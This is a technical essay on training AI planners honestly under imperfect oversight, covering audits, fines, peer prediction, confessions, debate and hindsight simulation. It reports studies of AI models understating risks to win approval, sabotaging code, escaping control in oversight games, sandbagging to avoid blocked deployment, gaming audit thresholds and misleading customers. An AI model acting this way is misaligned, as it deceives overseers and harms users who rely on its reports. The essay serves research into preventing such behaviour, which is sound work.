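Hidden evidence can distort training even if the reviewer is highly competent. In 2024, Lang and colleagues modelled a reviewer who sees some observations of what an AI system did, works out which events could have produced them, and scores the average value of those events. They proved that if feedback is unlimited and training assumes the reviewer saw everything, the system learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks (J_obs) rather than how good it is (J), which is what the developer wanted to maximise.

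The gap between these two averages is

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the reviewer overrates what happened, and E⁻ is the average amount by which the reviewer underrates it. Compare the behaviour that is truly best with the behaviour that looks best. Unless one behaviour happens to be both, moving to the better-looking one raises J_obs or lowers J, and it can't do the reverse to either. The gap must therefore grow, so E⁺ must rise, E⁻ must fall, or both.

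Suppose a reviewer judges migrations only from a summary and a test log. The best migration is worth 10 but looks worth 8, because some of its safeguards don't show. In a second migration, the planner hides the warnings, so it is worth 7 but looks worth 9. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. In a third, the planner spends hours documenting the safeguards for the reviewer, so it is worth 9 and looks worth 9. They call this overjustification, because the planner gives up real value to make a good impression. The reviewer would prefer both of these to the best migration.

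If each answer is either right or wrong and the reviewer always feels certain, E⁺ is the probability that the system gives a wrong answer and the reviewer accepts it. The theorem doesn't give the size of the errors, and it assumes that training finds the best-looking behaviour. But it does show that skill alone isn't enough. Either the reviewer needs to see more, for example by reading the logs directly or judging after outcomes are known, or the developer has to model what the reviewer would believe. In the migration example, a reviewer who reads only the planner's summary of the logs would miss many false claims, however much they knew about databases.

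### When the planner is more capable than the reviewer

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes with the capability gap, using games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. They rated general ability with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player with a 400-point lead should win about ten games in eleven. They then calculated how often a chain of models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one, could bridge a 400-point gap. With the best number of steps, all the steps succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about hidden flaws in code, and 9.4% in a simulated escape from a company's control. The rates were lower for stronger systems.

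The wide range matters more for planning than any single figure. In debate, models with greater general ability were better judges but hardly better debaters. In the coding game, stronger attackers won more often, but Engels and colleagues found that this was because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Among the hidden flaws that worked, those written by stronger models were no harder to spot. A more capable planner may therefore be better at writing false claims that fit the rest of the plan without being better at disguising them.

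The gap had a clearer effect in *FormalJudge* (2026), a study of AI agents that deceive their overseers. AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and more coherent false reasoning. Formal verification stayed above 90% accuracy even when a model with 7 billion parameters checked agents with 72 billion. A reviewer of a migration plan could get the same benefit for claims that a program can test, such as whether every table has a backup, but the probability of data loss is harder to test formally.

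### Adding a critic

A weak reviewer can also get help from a stronger model that looks for mistakes. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one instance of a model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem and a second instance agree or disagree with it. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with a setup in which the judge was given only the proposer's defence of its own work.

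The critic helped in three of five model pairings. In those three, judges accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before, so d rose while f stayed roughly the same, as would happen with greater expertise. A 10-point rise in d would increase the expected penalty in the migration example from 0.244 to about 0.281, still slightly below the approval gain of 0.3.

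In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The judges also checked solutions much less often after a critic had given its view, and summarised that view instead. A developer can test for both problems before training. Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique gives most of the benefit without them. But they didn't train the proposer on the verdicts, and a planner trained against a critic could learn to write misleading claims that both the critic and the judge miss.

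The best form of help may depend on the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two models try to resolve their disagreement step by step. With one pair of models, the collaborative method beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did worse than debate by 2.8% and 3.7% for two stronger judges. Agreement is easier for a weak judge to follow, but two planners with the same incentive to understate risk could agree on a figure that is too low. The difference reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers shouldn't assume a method that helps people will also help a small AI judge.

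### Comparing planners with one another

Peer prediction avoids asking the reviewer whether a claim is true. It rewards a report for helping to predict what somebody else with relevant information will report. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied this idea to language models. A small model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another participant's answer. The participant whose answer the expert saw earns

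log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

Suppose two planners independently read the migration logs, and the second reports a 1% risk of data loss. Before seeing either report, the expert gives a 20% probability that the second planner will report 1%. If the first planner also reports 1%, the expert raises that probability to 60%, and the first planner gains ln 3, or about 1.1 points. If the first planner reports 0.1% and the expert lowers the probability to 10%, the first planner loses about 0.7 points. The expert can calculate these scores without anyone knowing the real risk.

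Qiu and colleagues first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it using peer prediction scores from an expert with only 135 million parameters. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy. Direct judgments by a model with 7 billion parameters worked less well. In a separate test, AI judges did worse than chance at recognising deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than 100-fold. Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert has to rely on the participants' reports because it can't work out the answer alone, so honest reports help it more and misleading ones do more damage.

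This is encouraging for reviewers who know less than the planner, but it depends on several conditions. The main proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers relate, although a large and varied group of participants can partly replace that assumption. The scores tracked accuracy about half as well outside science and mathematics as within them, and for general knowledge, higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that had learned to deceive through training on human feedback. That model came from Wen's experiments, so the test is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first appears.

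Collusion is the most serious problem for planners. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is only one equilibrium of the original peer prediction method, and that participants can do at least as well by all giving uninformative reports. Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium scores higher than honesty in their version, but their proof doesn't cover participants who coordinate. In one of their experiments with four participants, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least half of the participants were deceptive, though a much smaller expert resisted this better.

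Copies of one planner can agree without deliberately coordinating. If rewards for approval have taught all of them to write 0.1% when the logs support 1%, their reports will predict one another well. The same is true if they share an honest but overly optimistic reading of the logs. The developer would need some participants that read the same logs but were never rewarded in training for getting a plan approved.

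## Penalties for caught misstatements: size against frequency

A larger penalty can make up for checking fewer claims, which saves reviewers' time. In the basic condition, checking 1% of claims with a penalty of 37.5 deters a planner exactly as well as checking 25% with a penalty of 1.5, because the expected penalty is about 0.244 in both cases. For 1,000 migration plans with 20 claims each, the reviewer would make 200 checks instead of 5,000.

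Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the average outcome, a government can lower the probability of conviction, raise the fine enough to keep the expected fine the same, and save money on police and courts without increasing crime. It can keep doing this indefinitely, so the cheapest policy is to convict very few offenders and fine them enormously. Becker saw a similar pattern in England and America in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when punishments were harsh and convictions rare. The argument fails for people who like risk, and Becker thought most offenders did.

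Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, set two limits on the argument. First, nobody can pay a fine larger than their wealth, so the probability of being caught can't fall below the level at which the largest possible fine still deters. Second, large but rare fines do extra harm to people who dislike risk. Even under a good policy, some people will break a rule because they gain more than the harm they cause, such as a driver who speeds to reach a hospital. If that driver dislikes risk, a small chance of ruin hurts them more than a certain, moderate fine with the same average. If catching people is cheap enough, it is therefore better to catch them often and fine them moderately.

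In theory, neither limit applies to a planner, because it has no wealth to exhaust and is trained on average reward. An experiment with language models suggests that this does not hold in practice.

### Audits with the same expected fine

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to answer general chat requests. At each of 600 steps, it wrote eight responses to each of 64 requests, about 307,000 in all. The everyday score, s, came from a reward model built on the same base model and trained on only 3,000 comparisons. The true-quality score, g, also called the gold score, was the average score from two 8-billion-parameter reward models.

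An unaudited response earned s, and an audited one earned

g − F · max(0, s − g − τ)

where F is the fine rate and τ is a tolerance. Wang and colleagues set τ so that only one response in ten had enough unearned reward to draw a fine before training. In three conditions, the audit rate multiplied by F was always 1.

Because audits feed the gold score into training, it is no longer a neutral measure of the outcome. Wang and colleagues therefore had two Gemma 4 models, unrelated to the models in training, compare responses from before and after reinforcement learning to the same 300 requests. The win rate in the table is the share of comparisons that favoured the later response. The last column gives the share of the gain in everyday score that had no matching gain in gold score.

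| Condition | Audit rate | Fine rate F | Win rate | Unearned share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 66.6% | 41% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 37% |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 20% |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 21% |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 11% |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 5% |
| Gold score for every response | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −26% |

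The negative figure means the gold score rose more than the everyday score did. Each row averages three training runs, except the last, which averages two.

When expected fines were equal, the win rate rose 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.5). Wang and colleagues had decided in advance that an interval entirely above zero would support frequent audits, while one within 3 points of zero would be consistent with Becker's model. Most of the improvement came between audit rates of 2% and 5%. Auditing 2% of responses with a fine rate of 50 was hardly better than not auditing.

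The last column supports Becker's argument better. Audits at 2% and 5% both cut the unearned share of the gain to about a fifth, so rare, severe audits did discourage unearned reward even though the responses barely improved. Unearned reward is arguably closer to understatement than the win rate is, but it is a less trustworthy measure here because the audits partly trained the model on the gold score used to calculate it.

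The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the fines, because a model audited 20% of the time learns from ten times as many gold scores as one audited 2% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested this by auditing 5% of responses without fines. That added 1.4 points to the win rate, compared with 4.3 points when they also charged fines, so the fines accounted for most of the gain at this audit rate. They didn't run the same test at 20%. Gold scores for every response add 9.1 points without fines, so the extra gold scores could account for much of the 4.8-point gain at 20%.

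In short pilot runs, Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the expected fine. An expected fine of 0.1 removed 17% of the unearned reward that full gold scoring would have removed. An expected fine of 1, ten times as large, removed 44%, less than three times as much.

The study is a preprint from October 2026, and its models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters. The responses answer ordinary chat requests and don't forecast risks. The study gives a developer good reason to doubt that equal expected penalties train a planner equally well, but it can't be used to choose an audit rate.

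### Targeted audits and better reward models

For the targeted audits, Wang and colleagues used a second everyday reward model, built on Llama. They audited any response that the Qwen reward model scored higher than the Llama one by more than a fixed threshold. They set the threshold to select 5% of responses, but the two models disagreed more as training went on, and the audit rate rose to 8.2%. Targeted audits raised the win rate by 0.26 points per thousand audits, compared with 0.28 for random audits at 5%, so targeting gave no clear advantage. Random audits at 20% added only about 0.08 points per thousand.

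A fixed threshold also lets a model avoid audits by staying just below it. Tax economists look for similar behavior, called bunching, by counting taxpayers who report incomes just under a level where the rules change. Wang and colleagues counted responses for which the disagreement between the two reward models fell just under the audit threshold, then compared the count with a smooth curve fitted to the surrounding data. The count was 3.7% above the curve under targeted audits and 0.1% above it under random audits. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, so the evidence for bunching is tentative. The model didn't escape audits on a large scale, since the audit rate went up.

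More accurate everyday scores reduced unearned reward without any penalties. In another test, Wang and colleagues had models write 64 responses to each request and kept the one with the highest everyday score. When the reward model had learned from 5,000 comparisons, 42% of the resulting gain was unearned. This share fell to 25% with 20,000 comparisons and 17% with 80,000. The test didn't train the models that wrote the responses, so the benefit may be smaller when a model can learn the reward model's weaknesses. For a planner, a better reward model would lower the approval gain b, so the developer would need a smaller penalty.

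### Why rare fines train differently

Suppose every audited response loses exactly F points. Auditing 2% of responses with a penalty of 50 lowers the model's score by an average of 1 point per response, and so does auditing 20% with a penalty of 5. If q is the fraction of responses audited, the variance of the penalty per response is F²q(1 − q), which is 49 for the rare, large penalty and 4 for the frequent, small one.

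Many training algorithms compare several responses to the same request. If a planner writes eight versions of the migration plan and understates the risk in four, the chance that none of the eight is audited is 85% at the 2% audit rate (0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85), but only 17% at the 20% rate. When none is audited, training compares the plans on approval alone and reinforces the understatement.

In the other groups, the rare fine is so large that it distorts the scores of unaudited plans. The algorithm that Wang and colleagues used compares each response with the average of the other seven. If one understated plan loses 50 points, that average falls by about 7.1 for each of the others. This raises the relative scores of all seven by about 7.1 points, including those of the three understated plans that nobody checked. With a fine of 5, the increase is only about 0.7.

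These boosts cancel out over many groups, but a training run has a limited number of them. At the start of Wang and colleagues' runs, a step of 512 responses would contain about one fined response at the 2% audit rate and about ten at the 20% rate. The lowest score any response received relative to the rest of its group was −28.7 at 2%, −7.5 at 20% and −1.3 without audits. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the advantage of frequent audits to this difference, because at low audit rates a few fined responses dominate each update. Larger batches would spread the fines more evenly but take more computing time.

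Other algorithms could weaken rare fines further. GRPO, which Cundy and Gleave used in their lie-detector experiments, usually divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. If one of eight otherwise equal plans is fined, its score is about 2.5 standard deviations below the group's average whether the fine was 5 or 50. Auditing a tenth as often and fining ten times as much would then remove roughly nine tenths of the deterrence. Limits on the size of each training update can have a similar effect. They act much like limited wealth in Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, because raising the fine beyond a certain point no longer increases what the offender loses.

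### Certainty and severity in people

Criminologists have reached a similar conclusion about people. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment". Nagin's later chapter in *Deterrence* clarifies that the evidence concerns the chance of arrest and doesn't show that a higher chance of conviction or prison after an arrest has the same effect.

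Nagin concludes from five studies of the threat of prison that making a long sentence longer deters few people, while a short one can deter if it is likely enough and unpleasant enough. In California, where a third serious offence could bring 25 years or more in prison, arrest rates were about 20% lower among people with two such convictions than in a comparable group with one. Longer sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Two other studies found no convincing drop in offending at the age when people start to face the tougher adult courts. By contrast, a randomised trial found that people had a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines when not paying was very likely to lead to a short stay in jail.

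He is also sceptical of the kind of evidence Becker cited on seven felonies. Early studies of differences between US states couldn't separate the effect of punishment on crime from the effect of crime on punishment. They also didn't separate crimes deterred by the threat of punishment from crimes prevented because offenders were locked up.

The human evidence agrees with Wang and colleagues' experiment but adds little to the case for frequent, mild penalties in training. One of Nagin's explanations for the human evidence is that people who are arrested can lose their economic standing and the respect of friends and family, whatever sentence follows. A planner loses only the reward that the developer deducts. The case for penalizing a planner often and mildly rests on one experiment and on how training algorithms handle rare, large penalties.

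### What large penalties do to honest claims

Replacing frequent, small penalties with rare, large ones doesn't change what honest claims lose to false alarms on average, but raising the penalty without reducing the checks increases that loss. If L rose from 1.5 to 15 in the migration example, a plan with 20 honest claims would lose 3.75 on average, nearly four times the reward for approval. That would give the planner a strong reason to write fewer checkable claims.

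A model can learn to avoid commitments when the reward favours doing so, as Wang and colleagues found in runs without audits. The models they trained with the Llama-based reward model often explained how to look up a fact instead of stating it. The share of simple factual questions left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% for the Qwen model and from 21% to 98% for the Llama model. The reward model's preferences caused this without any penalties. Heavy penalties could similarly push a planner towards statements such as "the risk depends on the environment". The developer could require a number for every listed risk, but the planner could still overstate the risks.

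Suppose the planner's information puts downtime anywhere from 2 to 6 hours, with every value equally likely. Each hour the planner states costs it 0.05 in approval. After the migration, the reviewer checks a quarter of such estimates and fines the planner for every hour by which the downtime exceeded the estimate. Stating a slightly higher figure always costs some approval, but it saves part of the fine only if the downtime turns out longer than stated and the reviewer checks. The planner's best estimate therefore depends on the fine:

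| Fine per hour of excess downtime | Planner's best estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 hours |
| 0.4 | 4 hours |
| 2 | 5.6 hours |

With a small fine, the planner still gives the most optimistic figure, while a large one makes it so cautious that the reviewer may reject a good plan. Fining errors in both directions mostly solves this problem. At a fine of 2 per hour of error, the planner does best by estimating 3.8 hours, and larger fines bring that estimate closer to the midpoint of 4. Fining overestimates is harder for rare events such as data loss, because one migration can't show whether the stated risk was too high.

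Heavier penalties also increase a planner's incentive to find wording that a reviewer will miss, and they can weaken the reviewer's incentive to keep checking.

### Small and large misstatements

If every penalty is raised towards the maximum, as Becker's argument implies, a large misstatement can't be punished more than a small one. Suppose that stating a 0.5% risk of data loss instead of the true 1% gains 0.1 in approval, while stating 0.1% gains 0.3. The expected penalty for both is 0.244 under the original flat penalty. The smaller misstatement then leaves the planner 0.144 worse off than honesty would, but the larger one leaves it 0.056 better off, so the planner has an incentive to choose the larger one.

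Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence "marginal deterrence", a standard topic in surveys such as Polinsky and Shavell (1998), *Public Enforcement of Law*. Under the earlier KL formula with β = 0.05, the extra gain of 0.2 multiplies the odds of the larger misstatement relative to the smaller one by e⁴, or about 55. Raising a flat penalty makes both misstatements rarer, but the 55-fold shift towards the larger one remains. A penalty that grows with the size of the error would reduce that shift, as would a reviewer who spots tenfold errors more easily than twofold ones.

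The fines in Wang and colleagues' experiment grew with the amount of unearned reward, and a tolerance exempted small amounts. A tolerance spares many honest mistakes, but it also lets the planner understate every risk slightly without being fined.

### Lower penalties for errors the planner reports

A developer can also reduce the penalty for an error that the planner admits. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of enforcement and found two advantages: the authority doesn't have to detect people who come forward, and those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one. In training, a certain penalty would also avoid the noise from rare fines.

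In the migration example, a planner that understates the data-loss risk and keeps quiet loses about 0.26 on average. If it can report the error after approval for a fee of 0.25, it does slightly better by reporting. Adding this option raises the pressure to understate only from 0.056 to 0.069, and the reviewer learns about the error without looking for it.

The fee has to stay close to the expected penalty. At 0.1, the planner could gain 0.3 from approval and lose only 0.1 to the fee, so the pressure to understate would rise to about 0.22. The planner also has to keep the approval gain when it reports. If the corrected plan went back to the reviewer and lost that gain, reporting would leave the planner 0.25 below the reward for an honest plan before penalties, whereas keeping quiet would leave it about 0.04 above. A developer can hardly let a dangerous migration go ahead to reward an admission,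 but training can score the plan and the admission separately, even if nobody carries out the plan.

### Confessions without a penalty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a training method that rewards honesty separately from the main answer. After the model answers, a further message asks for a confession, in which the model lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so a model that cheated keeps whatever it gained by cheating and can earn more by admitting it.

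OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, so the model failed to confess a larger share of its violations, unless it broke instructions every time. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, done with relatively little computation and data.

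A model can also fool the judge that scores its confession, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the reward. If a false denial fools the judge half the time and the judge accepts an honest admission more often than that, admitting the fault earns more reward on average. An admission is also easy to verify because the model can point to exactly what it did, whereas a judge looking for faults has to search the whole answer.

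An OpenAI experiment supports this argument. It deliberately used a weak judge for both the answers and the confessions. The tasks set a word count for each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write the required number after a sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words, and the judge caught fewer violations over time. Yet the model's confessions grew more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

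Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training, which made the model more likely to say clearly that its misbehavior had broken an instruction. Results seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it was trying to avoid a high score that would have stopped its deployment. A planner could likewise admit that its 0.1% figure doesn't match the logs without admitting that it chose the figure to win approval, but the first admission would be enough for a reviewer.

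Confessions should work best when a planner deliberately understates risk. OpenAI reports that almost all missed confessions came from real confusion, for example when the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake. A planner that has learned to be optimistic would also fail to confess, since it wouldn't know its figure was wrong.

Confessions also don't reduce the pressure to understate risk. The planner keeps the full approval gain of 0.3, and as OpenAI acknowledges, the method reveals bad behaviour but doesn't prevent it. If reviewers read the confession before deciding on the plan, the planner would lose approval by confessing honestly and would again have an incentive to hide the error. During training, the developer would have to keep confessions away from the reviewers whose verdicts set the reward, and use the confessions to measure how often the planner understates risk and which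 false claims those reviewers miss.

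## Delay between the claim and the feedback

Most of the examples so far set the delay weight w to 1, which means the whole penalty reaches the training update for the claim that caused it. Suppose reviewers check half of the claims in the migration plan instead of a quarter. The pressure to understate the risk of data loss is then 0.3 − 0.4875w. With prompt feedback (w = 1), the pressure is about −0.188 and the planner has an incentive to be honest, but once w falls below about 0.62, it again has an incentive to understate the risk.

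Delay lowers w when the training algorithm gives less weight to late rewards, when the penalty is applied to the wrong behaviour or arrives after training has ended, and when nobody ever learns the truth.

### How a late penalty loses its effect

Many reinforcement learning algorithms multiply a reward that arrives T steps after an action by γᵀ, where the discount factor γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty that arrives 49 steps after the claim has a weight of 0.61, which is just too little to deter the understatement. The approval arrives almost at once and keeps nearly its full value. A developer can correct this by setting γ to 1 or by raising the penalty. Training then becomes noisier, because discounting also reduces the effect of unrelated, much later events on the credit each action receives.

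Penalties that fall on the wrong behaviour are harder to correct. Suppose an agent writes the plan, carries out the migration in 200 steps, and gets one score for the result. As with a penalty for a whole plan, the effect on honest claims averages out over many runs, so w doesn't fall, but training needs more runs to single out the false claim. However, w does fall if the developer's records attach penalties to the wrong plans. Those penalties fall on honest and understated plans equally often, so they cancel out of the comparison, as false alarms do. If 40% of penalties are attached to the wrong plan, w is 0.6.

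Some penalties arrive too late to be used in the training run. Suppose a run lasts ten days and a migration's outcome takes four days to appear. Penalties then arrive in time only for plans from the first six days, so w averages 0.6 and understating risk has a net gain of a little under 0.01. The developer could hold back the approval reward until each outcome is known, and drop the plans from the last four days. Approval and penalty would then reach the same update, and w would be 1 for every plan used in training. But the planner would be learning from plans it wrote four days earlier, when it behaved differently, which would make the updates less reliable. If outcomes take months, w is 0 for the model that wrote the plans, although the records can still help to train its successor.

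### Costs emerge sooner than small risks

A job's downtime is known when the job ends. If the planner estimated two hours and the migration caused six, the estimate was wrong, whatever the reason. But a single migration without data loss is almost no evidence about whether the planner stated the risk correctly, because that outcome has a probability of 99.9% if the risk of data loss is 0.1% and 99% if it is 1%.

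If the true risk of data loss is 1% per migration, the chance that n migrations all go well is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A company that performs one migration a week would therefore need almost six years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one data loss. It would need 29 migrations if the true risk were 10%, and 2,995, or nearly 58 years, if it were 0.1%.

A developer can shorten the wait by pooling similar claims from many plans. If the planner states a 0.1% risk of data loss in each of 300 plans whose true risk is 1%, the developer should expect three losses, compared with 0.3 if the stated risk were correct. Even with accurate figures, there would be a 26% chance of at least one loss, so a single loss is weak evidence of understatement. The developer also can't tell from the pooled result which figures were too low, so a penalty based on it would apply to accurate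 and understated claims alike.

Within one plan, w may therefore be close to 1 for the cost and close to 0 for the risk of data loss. Penalties for cost overruns could then make the plan itself worse, because a planner can meet a low cost estimate by leaving out a test of the backups, and the extra risk would rarely show up during training.

### Scoring a stated risk

A fixed penalty for every data loss wouldn't help, since the loss occurs in 1% of migrations whichever figure the planner states. The penalty has to depend on the figure. Statisticians use proper scoring rules for this, which give the smallest average penalty to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster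 gave to the actual outcome. The table shows the penalties under these rules when the true risk is 1%.

| Outcome | Brier, 1% stated | Brier, 0.1% stated | Logarithmic, 1% stated | Logarithmic, 0.1% stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No data loss (99% of cases) | 0.0001 | 0.000001 | 0.0101 | 0.0010 |
| Data loss (1% of cases) | 0.980 | 0.998 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| Average | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | 0.0560 | 0.0701 |

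Stating a tenth of the true risk adds only about 0.00008 to the average Brier loss and 0.014 to the average logarithmic loss. To cancel the approval gain of 0.3, the developer would have to multiply the Brier score by about 3,700 or the logarithmic score by about 21. The logarithmic score suits small risks better because it responds to the ratio between the stated and true probabilities, not just their tiny difference.

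Even the logarithmic score, multiplied by 21, discourages understatement mainly through rare, severe penalties. In 99 of 100 migrations no data is lost and the lower figure scores about 0.19 better, but in the remaining one it scores about 49 worse. If training compares eight versions of a plan and tries each in a separate migration, there is a 92% chance that none of them loses data, and in those groups understating the risk does better on both approval and the score. Wang and colleagues found that rare, large fines trained models poorly under similar conditions. The Brier score would be noisier still, because even a planner that had honestly stated 1% would lose about 3,600 points after a data loss.

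Under a scoring rule, the planner can also still gain by moderately understating the risk, because the expected loss hardly changes near the true figure, while every reduction gains some approval. Suppose approval rises smoothly, by 0.3 for each tenfold reduction in the stated risk. With the logarithmic score multiplied by 21, the planner does best by stating a risk of about 0.39%. The multiplier would have to be about 129 for the planner to do best by stating 0.9%.

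For rare risks, comparing the claim with evidence is more practical than waiting for an outcome. If an expert reads the migration logs and estimates 1%, the developer can calculate the average extra loss from stating 0.1% and deduct it at once. With the multiplier of 21, the deduction is 0.3 for each plan, instead of 49 for one plan in a hundred. It has to be larger if experts check only some plans. This approach depends on the expert's skill and on how the reviewer chooses which claims to check, since even a quadratic score can favour false reports when the report affects its chance of being checked.

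### Showing evaluators a simulated outcome

A developer can also simulate a plan's consequences before the reviewer judges it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on chatbots that advise customers. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows evaluators the likely consequences of advice before they rate it.

Liang and colleagues define a user's utility as the discounted sum of the rewards that follow from the user's actions after the conversation. They then distinguish two estimates of it:

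- Foresight value: the average utility if the facts are as the person believes them to be after the conversation.
- Hindsight value: the average utility if the facts are as a separate model of the world predicts.

The conversation can influence what the user does in both cases. But the foresight value also depends on the user's beliefs, which the chatbot may have distorted, so training on it rewards the chatbot for raising expectations.

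A simulation has to end at some point, and a harm that would appear only after that doesn't affect the rating. Liang and colleagues prove that if the simulation covers N steps, the error in comparing the utility of two policies is at most γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ), where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards per step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, it takes about 460 steps to bring this limit below 1.

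The chatbots gave advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer chose among three products and needed one specific feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot saw a table with eight features for each product, some of them unspecified, while the customer had to ask. The customer's utility was −1 for buying a product without the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters played the customers and evaluators, simulated the outcomes, and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task.

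The table gives the shopping results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Ratings run from −1 to 1. With partial hindsight, the evaluator learned whether the chosen product met the requirement, but nothing about the other products. PPO is an on-policy algorithm, while DPO is off-policy.

| Training | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
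| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, partial hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

An average utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed, because no purchase has a utility below −1. Yet most of them gave the chatbot the top rating. Satisfaction rose and utility fell during training with immediate feedback, and the same happened in the restaurant and course tasks. On-policy training did more damage than off-policy training, as in Cundy and Gleave's experiments with lie detectors.

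Hindsight made utility positive, even when a much smaller model simulated the outcomes. Liang and colleagues report that satisfaction and utility aligned under full hindsight, when the evaluator had all the information about the outcome, though they show this only in graphs.

One failure shows why partial hindsight fell short. A customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three products had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and got the racks, so the simulated outcome didn't reveal the cheaper option. A planner could similarly describe an expensive migration accurately but leave out a safer or cheaper alternative, and the outcome would never reveal the omission.

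Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people, who each talked to one of two trained chatbots and decided what to buy. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with partial hindsight 3.69. Once buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71, respectively. True utility was −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with partial hindsight. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with immediate feedback and 23% with partial hindsight.

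The participants spent none of their own money, and the chatbots' answers came from a prepared set. In a separate check, the simulated evaluator agreed with the majority of participants in all ten scenarios. That is encouraging, but ten scenarios are too few to rule out disagreement in as many as a quarter of cases.

The benefit carried over to other topics. A model trained only on shopping conversations was given four hallucination tests, which measure how well a model avoids or recognises invented facts. It averaged 0.50 with hindsight and 0.43 with immediate feedback, compared with 0.44 before training. This modestly supports the hope that penalising visible falsehoods also makes a planner more honest about claims that nobody can check.

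### Whether the planner can influence the simulation

Liang and colleagues argue that a chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes, because they don't depend on what it told the user. This is plausible in the shopping task, because a product table fixed before the conversation determines whether a television has 8K resolution.

A simulator of database migrations has to read the plan, which the planner wrote. If the plan states a risk, the simulator may partly adopt that figure. If it predicts a risk halfway between the stated figure and the true 1%, it would produce an average of ten data losses in 1,000 simulated migrations for a plan that honestly states 1%, but only 5.5 for a plan that states 0.1%. The developer can remove the risk figures before the simulation, much as Liang and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. To test whether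 this works, the developer can change only the stated figure and see whether the simulated failure rate changes. But the planner can also mislead the simulator through the steps of the plan, for example by describing an untested rollback as tested, which would make the simulated migration safer.

A planner can also benefit from the simulator's mistakes without misdescribing its plans. If the simulator overlooks failures caused by incompatible text formats, training will favour plans that risk these failures over plans that spend time avoiding them. Even if the simulator's errors don't depend on how the planner describes a plan, they still depend on which plan it chooses.

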